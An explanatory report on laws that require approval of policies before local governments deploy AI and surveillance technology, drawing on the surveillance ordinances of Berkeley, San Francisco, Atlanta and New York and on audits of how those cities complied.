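# Conditioning AI deployment on adequate local governance

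## What does it mean to make deployment wait for governance?

Some laws impose a readiness condition, which forbids a public body to use an AI system until it has rules for that system and someone able to apply them. Most experience with these conditions comes from the United States, where over the past decade some cities and counties have required their police to get approval, usually from elected officials, before using surveillance technology. State legislatures, AI vendors and the federal government have also tried versions. Some versions cover facial recognition (software that identifies a person by matching a face image against a database), and others cover any AI that weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety. "Local governance" here means the rules, staff and oversight of the city, state or agency that will run the system.

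Berkeley, California, adopted a readiness condition in 2018. Under the Berkeley Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement*, the council must approve a use policy, the binding document on how an agency may use a technology and its data, before the city acquires or uses any new surveillance technology. In March 2026 the police department sought about $2 million of equipment and software from Flock Safety, including three drones and 16 fixed cameras, according to KTVU's *Berkeley delays vote on $2M Flock surveillance expansion*. The package also included software for viewing private cameras whose owners opt in, an investigative data tool called Nova, and a renewal of the police's 52 existing licence plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database. In *Public Safety Technology*, his request to the council as city manager, Buddenhagen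 (2026) pointed out that Flock would take 10 per cent off the new products if the city signed by the end of the month, but the city could not sign until the council had approved a use policy for the new technology.

Public comment filled the March meeting, and the Berkeley council did not vote. On 7 May it voted 5–4 to keep the plate readers for up to 12 more months. It sent the drones and cameras to a competitive bidding process with no end date, as The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports. Brent Blackaby, the councilman who wrote the motion, said, "Tonight, it's more important to get it right than to get it fast." Similar arguments have arisen elsewhere in California. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) traces the heated hearings on drone policies partly to a 2021 state law.

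### The five parts of a readiness condition

A readiness condition has five parts: what it blocks, what must exist first, who decides whether it exists, by when, and what happens if nobody decides. Berkeley's law covers all five, though readers have to infer some of them.

Outside emergencies, the city manager needs the council's approval even to seek or accept grant money for surveillance technology, and then to acquire it, use it or share its data with an outside body. Using an approved tool for a new purpose needs fresh approval. Somebody still has to judge whether a given tool is covered by these rules. In March, Buddenhagen asked only for authority to sign a contract for Nova, which combines dispatch calls, police records and digital evidence. After the May vote, the council required the investigative software and the private video streams to be resubmitted under the surveillance ordinance.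 An agenda from the City of Berkeley (2026) lists 22 October as the due date for the committee reviewing them.

The Berkeley Municipal Code's *Acquisition and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2018) requires an impact report and a use policy before the city deploys a surveillance technology. The impact report must cover eleven subjects, including the likely effects on civil liberties, the alternatives the city considered and the experience of other governments. The use policy must cover twelve, including how long the city keeps data, who else may see it, staff training and auditing. The council must then find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties as far as its purpose allows, and that no feasible alternative would do a similar job with less intrusion.

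The council makes the decision, but a civilian oversight body, now the Police Accountability Board (PAB), first has 30 days to review each use policy. If the board objects or does nothing, the city manager may still move the proposal forward. The council has no deadline, and the technology stays off until it votes, so the council can block a proposal by not acting, but the board cannot.

Without a readiness condition, delay usually lets the police continue what they are already doing. WAMC's *Troy council pauses action on proposal regulating use of Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the city council of Troy, New York, postponed action for 60 days on a proposed law about the data that Flock's cameras collect. The pause did not stop the cameras, so the police could keep using them without new limits. In Berkeley, by contrast, the police do not get new drones while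 the council is undecided.

The Berkeley case raises two complications. First, a condition may stop constraining a system once the system has been approved. The council had approved the plate readers' policy in 2023, so the 2026 renewal needed only contract authority, and members who wanted the readers removed had a chance to act because the contract was about to expire. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has a similar law, a city lawyer told councillors that the ordinance did not explicitly let them revoke an approval, Cambridge Day reported. A careful drafter would therefore also ask how long an approval lasts. Second, the condition is not always the cause of a delay. Berkeley approved its fixed cameras in 2023, but they then stayed in planning largely because they lacked permits from the state road agency and the power utility, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley police surveillance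 camera plans are back on track* (2025).

### Bans, moratoria, permissions and deadlines

Public debate often runs together several rules that behave quite differently, and the five parts pull them apart.

| Type of rule | What it blocks | What must exist first | Who decides | By when | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | All use | Nothing would suffice | Only lawmakers, by repeal | No date | Use stays illegal |
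| Dated moratorium | All use, for a time | Nothing; time passes | No one | Fixed date | Use becomes legal |
| Conditional moratorium | A whole class of systems | Stated safeguards | Often unnamed | Usually no date | Use stays illegal |
| Permission requirement | Each system in turn | An approved policy for that system | A named body | Usually no date | The system stays off |
| Comply-or-stop rule | Continued use after a deadline | Stated safeguards | The agency or its overseer | Fixed date | The agency must switch it off |

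A ban is not strictly a readiness condition, because no amount of governance lifts it. Berkeley also has a ban, in the same section of its code. In 2018 the city listed facial recognition software among the technologies that needed council approval, so the police could have asked for it. A 2019 amendment forbade city staff to obtain or use it, with narrow exceptions such as information that reaches them unsolicited.

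A moratorium with a fixed end date fails the definition for a different reason. Legislators who pass one usually hope to write rules before it expires, but use becomes legal again on that date whether or not the rules exist.

The remaining three do make use depend on governance. A conditional moratorium covers a whole class of systems, so a single decision to lift it frees every agency and vendor at once. A permission requirement such as Berkeley's works system by system, so the council can accept plate readers while holding back drones. A comply-or-stop rule applies to systems already in service, which makes withholding them politically harder. Not buying a drone takes no effort, but switching off software that staff use every day does, and the people who depend on it have good reason to seek a waiver, an official's recorded decision to excuse one system from a required safeguard.

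### What "adequate governance" can mean

All of these rules assume that someone can tell when governance is good enough, and "adequate" can mean at least three things: that rules exist in writing; that someone has the staff, money and legal power to apply them; and that people follow them. Each can be true without the next. When the Los Angeles police paused their use of Flock's plate readers in July 2026, Councilmember Ysabel Jurado's office demanded all three. Its statement, *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Issues Statement Following LAPD's Pause of Flock Safety Technology* (2026), called for clear rules, meaningful oversight and full compliance with the city's sanctuary laws, which limit help to federal immigration enforcement.

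Written rules are the easiest to check, and Berkeley had many. Buddenhagen counted 23 public meetings on these technologies over more than three years, and the contract his lawyers negotiated gave the city ownership of its data and financial penalties for breaches. The city's capacity for oversight looked weaker. The PAB (2026) received the contract on 10 March, two weeks before the scheduled vote, and could review it only briefly before writing to the council. Its main worry was that one company's platform would hold the department's entire active surveillance system. A volunteer or thinly staffed board can have the right to review everything and still lack the time to read it. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, could confirm active oversight in only seven of the 14 places with such laws, though some of the others were small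 towns that may have had nothing to review.

The council was divided over compliance. Flock had a poor record on data sharing, and its representative told members that it had since removed all sharing with federal agencies. City staff had asked other agencies involved in the publicised cases what went wrong, and attributed the problems to permissive default settings rather than policy violations or overrides by the vendor. That is reassuring about motives, but it also suggests that software settings can conflict with a sound policy without anyone deciding to break a rule. Mayor Adena Ishii voted no because she did not trust Flock or the federal government to respect local protections, however well the city drafted them. Rashi Kesarwani, who voted yes, answered that nobody could ever have a complete guarantee, and that she gave equal weight to the risk of violent criminals escaping without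 the readers. More drafting would not have resolved their disagreement, which was about whether people would follow the policy.

Nobody can observe whether police follow the rules for a camera they have not yet switched on. If a city requires proof of compliance before first use, the evidence has to come from a limited trial or from other cities' records, which is presumably why Berkeley's impact report must include the experience of comparable governments. Otherwise, compliance has to be tested later, through expiring approvals or a comply-or-stop rule. Most permission requirements involve only a check of documents at the start.

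### Where the idea comes from

The American version grew out of an argument about democracy and the police. Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015), in *Democratic Policing*, observed that most public agencies must act under specific legislation or rules on which the public can comment, while police forces enforce the criminal law under broad mandates that predate drones and bulk data. Courts step in afterwards, and they mostly ask whether a practice is constitutional, seldom whether it works or is worth its cost. The article's central claim is that policing agencies "may only act pursuant to sufficient democratic authorization", through legislation, public rulemaking or some new process suited to small towns. Courts could help by refusing to defer to police practices that lack such authorisation. Ponomarenko and Friedman, in *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, call this advance authorisation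 "front-end" accountability, in contrast to "back-end" accountability, which starts after something has gone wrong.

The idea was not new, as the two scholars acknowledge. A presidential commission pressed for better police policies in 1967, and several scholars argued for police rulemaking in the 1970s. The idea made little headway, partly, they say, because elected officials dislike taking responsibility for crime rates. Police have not always objected. Friedman recalls officials of the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, telling a presidential task force that they disliked civilian review boards but welcomed bodies that involve the public in making policy.

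Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, found that local governments acquired surveillance technology with little scrutiny from elected officials. Seattle's council approved a police drone without realising it. One member, Nick Licata, said he learned of the approval two years later, when he found drones on a committee table. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would network the city's surveillance systems. In San Diego, elected officials barely knew that an agency they supervised had built a facial recognition system. Federal grants paid for all three projects, so local budget debates did not expose them. Crump proposed that police write an impact assessment and a use policy, and get both approved, before applying for the money. The timing matters because once a grant is in place, a council can only accept or refuse free equipment, and a poor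 city will usually accept it. Berkeley's law, passed two years later, likewise requires approval before the city applies for a grant.

Crump also argues that the decision should be local because places differ in crime, politics and how far residents trust their police, and may reasonably reach different answers. Bay Area cities have since responded differently to the same data-sharing failures by the same vendor, with Oakland and Richmond keeping their Flock contracts and El Cerrito, Mountain View and Santa Cruz ending theirs. The weakness of local control, as Crump concedes, is that many towns lack the money or interest to do the work. Ponomarenko (2019), in *Rethinking Police Rulemaking*, went further, rejecting public rulemaking as the main remedy and arguing for permanent administrative bodies that would stand in for the public. Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*,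 still found police gathering personal data in bulk "largely in a regulatory vacuum".

The international version rests on human rights. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked states to suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI, saying that assessing and fixing its dangers takes time. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) reports that governments and companies had rushed systems into use, and that people had lost social security benefits to faulty tools or been arrested after flawed facial recognition matches. The UN report behind the call recommends moratoriums "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". The recommendation is not binding, and it is incomplete as a readiness condition. It describes what to block and, broadly, what must exist, including privacy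 laws and independent regulators with enforcement powers and enough resources, but it sets no date and does not name who would declare the safeguards adequate.

The report also applies different standards to different technologies. For remote biometric recognition in public spaces, the authorities must show that they comply with privacy standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects, which is demanding but testable. Elsewhere the report would keep high-risk technology suspended until it is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights". No system that people operate could meet that standard, so the moratorium, read literally, would be a ban.

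The democratic argument and the human rights argument often lead to the same law, but they can support different conclusions about a particular system. After full debate, an elected council can authorise a policy that a human rights body would reject, and an agency can build excellent safeguards that voters never saw. Berkeley's ordinance requires both a public vote and a finding that civil liberties are safe, but the same council does both, so a majority that wants the cameras also decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

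## How does a surveillance ordinance make use depend on approval?

Berkeley's law is one of a family of surveillance ordinances. The movement for these laws began in 2014, when California affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) developed a model text. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first one in 2016, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns for them. Fidler counted 14 places with such laws in 2020, and the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* (2026) counted 26 in December 2026.

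San Francisco's surveillance ordinance is a useful example because the city has amended it several times and city auditors have examined how it works. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, passed it in 2019 by 10 votes to 1, and it took effect without the mayor's signature.

### What the law covers

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) defines surveillance technology as any software or device "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect, keep, process or share sound, images, locations, biometric data and similar information that someone could link to a person or group. Because the definition includes software, it covers a good deal of AI. The listed examples include license plate readers, body cameras, gunshot detectors, voice recognition and programs that forecast crime.

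The ordinance does not cover ordinary office equipment, parking ticket devices, routine business databases, or the systems in which police keep dispatch and case records. Excluding police records is awkward because products such as Nova, the tool Berkeley's police wanted, work by combining those records. The district attorney and the sheriff, whose powers come from state law, can also exempt a technology by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions.

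For everything else, a department needs approval before it seeks funding for surveillance technology, acquires or borrows it (even for free), or uses it for a purpose or in a place that the existing policy does not mention. It also needs approval before agreeing to use someone else's equipment or regularly receive data from it. Otherwise, a department could avoid the process by subscribing to a private company's cameras.

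### From impact report to vote

The San Francisco Controller's Office, in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), described the process as its auditors found it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) then changed some of the steps. A purchase now goes roughly like this:

1. The department answers a set of questions to establish whether the item is surveillance technology and whether an approved policy already covers the intended use. If one does, the department can go ahead.
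2. If none does, it writes an impact report on how the technology works, where it may go, what it costs, how it could affect civil liberties, whether a vendor will hold the data, and what happened when other governments tried it.
3. It drafts a use policy, which must state the authorised and forbidden uses, who may see the data, how long the department keeps it, what training staff need, and what sanctions follow a breach.
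4. The Committee on Information Technology, a panel made up mostly of department heads, considers the draft at a public hearing and recommends that the supervisors adopt, change or reject it.
5. The department posts the report and the draft policy online at least 30 days before the supervisors first consider them in public.
6. The supervisors vote on the policy as an ordinance, which takes two votes of the full Board and then goes to the mayor for signature or veto.

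Until December 2024, the committee wrote the policy from the department's report. Departments now write the first draft themselves. They know the equipment better than the committee does, but they also want it and have the most to gain from loose terms.

San Francisco's supervisors have declared that they will approve a policy only if they find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that it will safeguard civil rights and civil liberties, and that the uses it allows will not be based on discriminatory factors or burden any community more than others. The ordinance gives no method for weighing a privacy loss against a crime solved. Berkeley and Oakland, unlike San Francisco, also require that no less intrusive alternative would do the job. That test is useful because a council can check it against actual products, whereas a judgment that benefits outweigh costs will usually reflect what the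 majority already favors.

Once a technology is approved, the department must report on it within a year and then every two years (every year before the 2024 amendment). Each report covers how the department used the technology, complaints, violations of the policy, and evidence that the technology works. The ordinance sets no expiry date for approvals. In Yellow Springs, Ohio, by contrast, the village council must hold a hearing on each annual report and then fix or discontinue any technology that no longer meets the standard for approval.

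Anyone may sue the city over a violation, without showing that the technology recorded them, and a court can order the city to comply. A plaintiff who wins recovers legal costs but no damages. Before suing, the person must give the city written notice and 30 days to fix the violation. EFF objects that this notice period encourages agencies to ignore the law until somebody threatens to sue, and points out that Oakland has no such period and allows damages. The objection is fair, but the right to sue still has some force against new equipment. The posting period alone lasts 30 days, so a department caught using an unapproved tool could not get approval in time and would in practice have to stop using it to avoid the suit. The supervisors deleted a draft clause that would have made knowing violations a misdemeanour.

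### Emergencies and old equipment

Two clauses allow use before approval. One, the urgent-use exception, covers an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. A department may then acquire or use unapproved technology, but only to respond to that emergency, and it must stop after seven days or when the danger ends, whichever comes first. It must discard data unrelated to the emergency unless a court or another law requires otherwise, and report to the supervisors within 60 days.

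A readiness condition needs some emergency exception. Without one, officials facing a kidnapping would have to break the law to try to save the victim, and most would. The danger is that the exception grows until it covers ordinary police work. Some cities extend it to property damage, and EFF warns that police facing a large protest can always say that property is at risk. San Francisco defines emergencies narrowly but lets the department decide for itself that one exists, whereas in Berkeley only the city manager can allow emergency use. A report two months later also comes too late for anyone to stop a mistaken use. Yellow Springs requires notice within ten days.

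Grandfathering, which lets departments keep using existing technology while its approval is pending, has proved the larger gap. Departments had 60 days to list the systems they already used and 180 days, with possible extensions, to propose a policy for each. A draft of the ordinance would have required a department to stop using an existing system if the supervisors did not approve its policy within 180 days of receiving it. The supervisors removed that requirement before passing the law, so a department may keep using the system until they enact an ordinance on its policy.

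The department can therefore keep using old equipment if the supervisors don't vote. Waiting has no downside for the department or for supervisors who would prefer to avoid the vote. More than five years after the law passed, 31 of these older systems still had no approved policy. The 2024 amendment replaced the 180-day deadline with a public status report every six months.

There is a decent argument for grandfathering existing technology. Probation officers in San Francisco use GPS trackers, and it would be reckless to switch those off because a committee was behind on its paperwork. But a city can set a deadline for the transition. Davis, California, gave its agencies four months to submit policies and required them to stop using any system that the council did not approve within four regular meetings. EFF would hold old technology to a higher standard than new technology, because years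 of use should have produced evidence of what it does.

San Francisco largely removed its readiness condition for police in March 2024, when voters passed Proposition E, though the condition still applies to most other departments. Supporters presented the measure as a way to cut the police's administrative burden. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, the police may now acquire and use new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy. After that they may keep using it unless the supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. By then, officers will have built a year of habits around the technology.

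### A people counter and a drone

The San Francisco auditors used two examples to show that the law treats different devices alike, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park and an aerial drone with facial recognition. They treat the counter as covered, presumably because the law's definition extends to information about groups. A department that wants one must therefore write an impact report on how counting visitors affects civil liberties, draft rules on data retention, staff training and complaints, go through a hearing, wait the 30 days, and win two votes of the full Board.

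The drone needs the same hearing, posting period and votes as the people counter, plus extra paperwork for its facial recognition software. San Francisco bans its departments from using facial recognition, so no use policy can authorise it. A department may still buy a drone with the function built in if it certifies that it is not buying the drone for that purpose. The city's purchasing office must also record that the function comes as standard, that the city needs the drone's other functions, and that the vendor offers no version without it.

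Those steps can take more than a year. San Francisco Public Works' *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2026), which governs the department's drones, lists a committee review in July 2020 and a Board review in August 2021. That gap may be longer than usual, because the pandemic had disrupted city work and the supervisors had adopted their first surveillance technology policy only in July 2021.

Most of these requirements don't apply to drones the police use for vehicle pursuits. Proposition E exempted those drones from the ordinance, and according to the auditors they may use facial recognition. It also exempted fixed street cameras, which the police chief can approve after community meetings under the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*. A people counter in a park therefore needs its own ordinance, while a police pursuit drone that can recognise faces does not.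 The auditors concluded that the city may be wasting effort on low-risk uses while leaving high-risk ones without oversight.

As a remedy, they suggested the system in San Jose, California. The city's Digital Privacy Office grades each proposed use by its purpose (helping people or punishing them), the data it collects (anonymous, identifying or sensitive), and whether the people affected receive notice and give consent. The grade determines the review process, and only high-risk uses go to the city council.

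| Risk of the use | What the department prepares | How the public takes part | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The risk assessment only | No formal step | Digital Privacy Office |
| Middle | A use plan | Online comment | Digital Privacy Office |
| High | A use plan and a privacy review | Online comment and in-person meetings | Digital Privacy Office, after review by the city manager's office and the city council |

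The people counter would almost certainly count as low risk, and the office could clear it without a use plan. Police use of the drone to scan a crowd would be high risk. Because San Jose grades uses, the same drone could be rated lower risk when inspecting a roof with its face software off. San Francisco gets a similar result by a clumsier method, since its use policies must also list what a device may and may not do.

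Grading has its own drawbacks. If the privacy office grades a risky use as low-risk, elected officials may never hear of it. The office also needs staff who can do the grading. San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time staff and one part-timer, while San Francisco's committee, which received no new money to administer the ordinance, had assigned one person. San Francisco's supervisors rejected the auditors' recommendation in 2025, giving two reasons that seem to conflict. They said that the committee already takes a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for consistency.

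### Who advises and who decides

Few council members can judge a technical proposal without help, so several cities have a separate body review it first. In Oakland, this is the Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of volunteers with a demonstrated interest in privacy. The commission grew out of residents' fight against the networked surveillance centre that Crump describes. It advises the council, which decides under an ordinance that does not treat approval as the default.

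San Francisco assigned the review to an existing committee, which had 13 department heads and two members of the public when EFF described it. Paid officials can give a proposal time that volunteers may not have, but a department head may hesitate to refuse a colleague whose help she will need later. EFF declines to say which model is better. That probably depends on whether a city has more trouble with overworked reviewers or with reviewers who approve proposals too readily.

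New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act relies on disclosure alone. Residents have 45 days to comment on proposed police technology, longer than the 30 days' notice in San Francisco or Davis. But their comments go to the police commissioner, and the Act gives the city council no power to refuse a technology. EFF attributes this to structural limits on the council's control of the police. Disclosure can still embarrass a department or give a journalist a lead. Measured against the five parts of a readiness condition, however, the Act falls short because it leaves the decision with the agency that wants the equipment, so public opposition can delay a tool but cannot prevent its use.

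### The laws of 2026

Cities have kept adopting these laws this year, after a series of disputes over license plate readers. Austin, Texas, added a surveillance chapter to its city code in April by a 10–0 vote, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a site that tracks the council. The chapter applies to every city department. A City of Austin document on requirements for such rules calls for council approval before a department accepts grants or donations for surveillance technology outside the annual budget. The projects Crump studied escaped notice through this kind of funding.

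Urbana, Illinois, followed in early August. WAND's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations* reports that the council must now approve new police databases as well as new technology. The database requirement goes further than San Francisco's rules, which exempt police records systems, and it matters because much of what AI adds to policing comes from searching data that a department already holds.

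Cincinnati has so far done less. In September its council adopted a motion seeking guidelines for the use of plate readers, cameras and drones (Steffen, 2026, *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how*). A motion like this does not by itself restrict use of the technology while the guidelines are being written.

Atlanta's ordinance writes risk tiers into law. The council debated a three-tier plan in November (Llerena, 2026, *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*) and approved the ordinance unanimously on 7 December. As the ACLU of Georgia described the bill four days before the vote, Level I covers routine equipment such as dashboard cameras. Level II covers plate readers, gunshot detectors, new camera networks and some drone programmes. Level III covers facial recognition, persistent tracking of individuals,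 major integration of databases, and AI that profiles, ranks or makes predictions about people. Departments must produce an impact report and a use policy for Levels II and III, but only Level III requires a public hearing and the council's approval.

Unlike San Francisco's ordinance, Atlanta's rules include an explicit category for AI that assesses people and don't require the council to vote on minor matters. 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta City Council approves new Flock camera regulations despite privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the city must also publish a list of its surveillance technology, conduct regular audits and report every year. An oversight panel will include council members, community representatives and a technical expert chosen by the ACLU.

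The ACLU of Georgia analyzed the bill and found no duty to delete data collected in breach of the ordinance. It also complained that residents would need to file records requests to see reports and audit findings. After the vote, the ACLU of Georgia (2026) called the ordinance a missed opportunity for community input, but welcomed the council's intention to keep working on the issue.

The group's proposal would require a council vote and a hearing for every surveillance contract or donation worth more than $20,000. It would also require an impact report and a use policy for all surveillance technology. A price threshold can miss a powerful tool that a vendor bundles with another product for free. The Municipality of Anchorage (2026) gives this as a reason for its own ordinance, after a contract there included plate readers at no additional cost.

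The choice of tiers matters most for Level II of Atlanta's bill. As the ACLU of Georgia described the bill, police could add more Flock cameras at this level with an impact report and a use policy but without the council's approval. Several officers in the Atlanta area have recently faced criminal charges or discipline over allegations that they used Flock's cameras for personal searches.

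## Have cities kept to their surveillance ordinances?

Atlanta's ordinance is too new to have a compliance record, but the oldest surveillance ordinances are about ten years old, and auditors, judges and scholars have examined how several cities followed theirs. Cities have mostly put new equipment through the required steps, though often late or out of order. They have done much worse with equipment they already owned, and cities that skipped a step have rarely faced consequences.

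### Early verdicts

In 2020 Fidler examined whether the 14 places that then had surveillance ordinances were doing anything under them. Seven were active, four were inactive, two had laws too new to judge, and public documents did not settle the matter for Nashville. Among the active places, Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had approved purchases or policies, sent policies back for revision and completed their annual reports, while Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had so far only produced reports. Fidler concluded that most cities that had tried to regulate surveillance were adhering to good ordinances, and urged others to follow. The main complaint concerned vendors, because only three of the 14 places banned the nondisclosure agreements that companies use to keep their tools from scrutiny in court.

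DeGroff and Cahn (2021) reached a similar view a few months later in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, written for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), a New York privacy group, and the law firm Hogan Lovells. Their strongest evidence was about transparency. Cambridge's second annual report ran to 62 pages and covered more than 40 technologies across 23 departments, but after reading it, a city council committee asked for much more information, including how many gunshots reported by residents had been missed by ShotSpotter, the city's network of gunfire sensors.

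Oakland went furthest in applying its ordinance. Its privacy commission rejected reports that lacked detail and debated the police's drone policy at three meetings, partly out of concern that officers would fly drones over large crowds. The council approved the drones in December 2020, but only models whose capabilities matched the policy, and it barred the police from spending city money on them. This is fairly good evidence that a readiness condition can change what a department acquires.

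DeGroff and Cahn also raised concerns about cities that made the documents hard to find or filed boilerplate. Even a good report leads to change only if someone outside government reads it and presses the council to act.

Rebecca Williams, in the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, was gloomier in April 2021. Fifteen of the 16 laws Williams reviewed required an annual report, but Williams could find 2020 reports for only five places. Some of the others may have been late, since the year had ended less than four months earlier. Williams also found no readily available evidence that any city had used its enforcement powers, such as disciplining staff or cancelling a contract. Several of the available reports gave little basis for their conclusions, and Seattle's based its assessment of a tool's effect on equity solely on the lack of complaints about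 it.

All of these assessments are more than five years old, and they relied on public documents about laws that were then new. Such documents can show that an agency held a hearing or filed a report, but it usually takes an auditor with access to the agency's records to find out what it failed to do.

### San Francisco's audit

Auditors at the San Francisco Controller's Office had that access and reported in October 2025. To test approvals, they took 11 of the 22 departments that had an approved use policy and examined one technology in each. To test annual reporting, they took 12 departments with policies dating from 2021 and read what each had filed on one technology in 2022 and 2023. They chose both samples for convenience, not at random, so a finding about "most" of the 11 departments is weak evidence about the other 11. The counts of technologies and policies are more reliable because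 they come from the city's own inventories.

Most departments skipped steps in the ordinance's approval procedure. The auditors thought this did little harm because each use policy becomes an ordinary city law, so the Board of Supervisors posts the draft on its own website whatever the department does. But elsewhere in the audit they write that late and missing posts deprived people of a chance to comment. The lapses probably did little harm to advocates who follow the Board's agenda, though they probably kept residents who look for policies on the department's website from commenting.

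The serious failure concerns technologies that predated the law. Departments had until 27 December 2019 to submit a policy for each one. The Committee on Information Technology, which runs the process, granted one 90-day extension and no formal ones after that, and the supervisors did not adopt the first policy until July 2021. By August 2024 the city had 53 use policies, but 31 of the older technologies still had none. The police owned 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. They did have approved policies for some of their most disputed tools, including plate readers and ShotSpotter.

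The supervisors adopted those 53 policies over 37 months, or about 1.4 a month. At that pace the 31 older technologies would take about 22 months, if no department asked for anything new in the meantime. Counting from June 2019, when the law passed, the pace falls to about 0.85 a month and the 31 would take three years. The original 180-day deadline looks unrealistic, since even at the faster pace the city would have completed only eight or nine policies in that time.

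The committee blamed the delays on the number of policies, the need for legal review, its own staffing, the uneven capacity of departments and the pandemic. Staffing is a plausible cause, since the committee had one full-time employee working on the ordinance, but it can't be the whole explanation, because grandfathering left the police with little to gain by finishing the policies.

Another 48 technologies are exempt from the process. The district attorney has exempted 26 and the sheriff 22, in letters arguing that the required disclosures would help criminals avoid detection. The exemptions are lawful, but they mean that San Francisco's probation officers need an approved policy for GPS trackers while the sheriff's deputies do not. The auditors suggested requiring policies and reports from these offices too, while keeping the sensitive parts confidential. Including the backlog, 79 technologies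 have no approved policy. There are 53 policies in force, though one policy may cover more than one technology. A compliance rate for the ordinance would leave out the exempt technologies.

The backlog led to a legal challenge. In June 2023 Secure Justice, a California advocacy group, wrote to the city alleging that the police had broken the law by not submitting their policies on time. The city had 30 days to fix this, which was not feasible at 1.4 policies a month. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which made the ordinance easier for the police to obey by exempting them from much of it, including its rules on body cameras. Secure Justice sued that July.

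### Annual reports that came on time

San Francisco's departments had a perfect record on one measure. They submitted the annual reports on all 12 sampled technologies by the deadline.

Some of the reports contained almost no information. In its report on its drones, the Fire Department wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy", without saying what the drones did. The homelessness department wrote that its cameras had been effective in keeping shelter clients safe, but gave no data. Neither report helped supervisors judge whether the technology was worth its cost and its risk to privacy.

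San Jose's report for 2023 on its gunshot detectors is a useful example. Of roughly 270 alerts between late February and the end of the year, 64 per cent were real gunfire, 19 per cent were false alarms, and the rest were duplicates or unexplained. False alarms fell from 42 in the first part of that period to 9 in the second. The city's privacy office also checked access logs to see whether police were following the rules. San Francisco's police also use gunshot detectors, but their latest report gave the number of alerts and not how many were correct.

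Emergency use was harder to audit because no one in San Francisco keeps a central list of it. The auditors could examine only the reports that departments had posted online, and only the police had posted any. Four of the six police reports arrived within the 60 days allowed, one was 8 days late and one was 45 days late. The police explained that the first late report was their first ever and that staff had been unsure whether the law covered the other incident. The auditors found both explanations reasonable. But if a department never reported an emergency use, nobody would know. Oversight of complaints also relies on self-reporting, because departments investigate allegations against themselves and then report how they handled them.

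The auditors made six recommendations, the main one being a change to risk-based oversight. The supervisors refused this change, arguing that the committee already worked that way in practice. They also pointed out that the city had revised the ordinance since Proposition E. The auditors recorded the point as contested and promised to look again in a later audit, because the revision came after the period they had studied.

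The City Administrator, who oversees the committee, accepted the other five. The office promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough staff. It also promised to tell departments by the end of September 2026, seven years after the law passed, that annual reports must show whether a technology's benefits justify its cost and its risk to privacy.

### Fitting new tools under old approvals

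An agency can also nominally comply with an ordinance by treating a new tool as a version of an old one. New York's police did this with Digidog, a 70-pound robot dog with lights and cameras. According to Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the police acquired it in August 2020, used it about half a dozen times, and withdrew it after a public outcry. It returned in 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams.

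New York's POST Act requires disclosure of surveillance tools but gives the council no power to refuse one. It also requires yearly audits by the inspector general for the police, an office in the city's Department of Investigation. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reports that the first audit, published in November 2022, found that the police had "largely complied", but that it was hard to tell from their policies what they were doing with which technology. According to the article, such policies could let the police bring in a tool like Digidog without informing City Hall.

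The second audit, in May 2024, covered five tools that the police had introduced in 2023. The NYC Department of Investigation lists them as a security robot, a GPS tracking system, a mobile app for biometric checks, an augmented reality app for smartphones and Digidog. The police had grouped Digidog under an existing policy, City & State (2024) reported. The inspector general's office made seven recommendations, including that Digidog get its own policy and that a single policy cover only sufficiently similar technologies. The police accepted five and rejected two, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025).

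The third audit, in December 2024, covered drones. This time the inspector general compared the police's conduct with their own published policy. Pozarycki (2024) reported in *NYPD's eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy* that the police had increased their use of drones without following the proper supervision or chain of command. The inspector general had completed three audits in the four and a half years after the Act passed, fewer than one a year. Still, under a law that requires only disclosure, the police had published a written standard, and an independent inspector had found that they did not meet it. San Francisco's law controls purchases more tightly and also tells the Controller to audit departments' use every year, but the city's auditors found no single body monitoring whether departments complied.

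In April 2025 the New York council responded to the audits with three bills. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Public Safety* (2025), one strengthens the Department of Investigation's ability to audit, another clarifies the Act so that use policies are more comprehensive, and the third requires the police to publish a facial recognition policy and conduct annual audits. The mayor returned the audit bill, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025), without signing it, and it became law. All three bills concern information, so the police still decide whether to adopt a tool.

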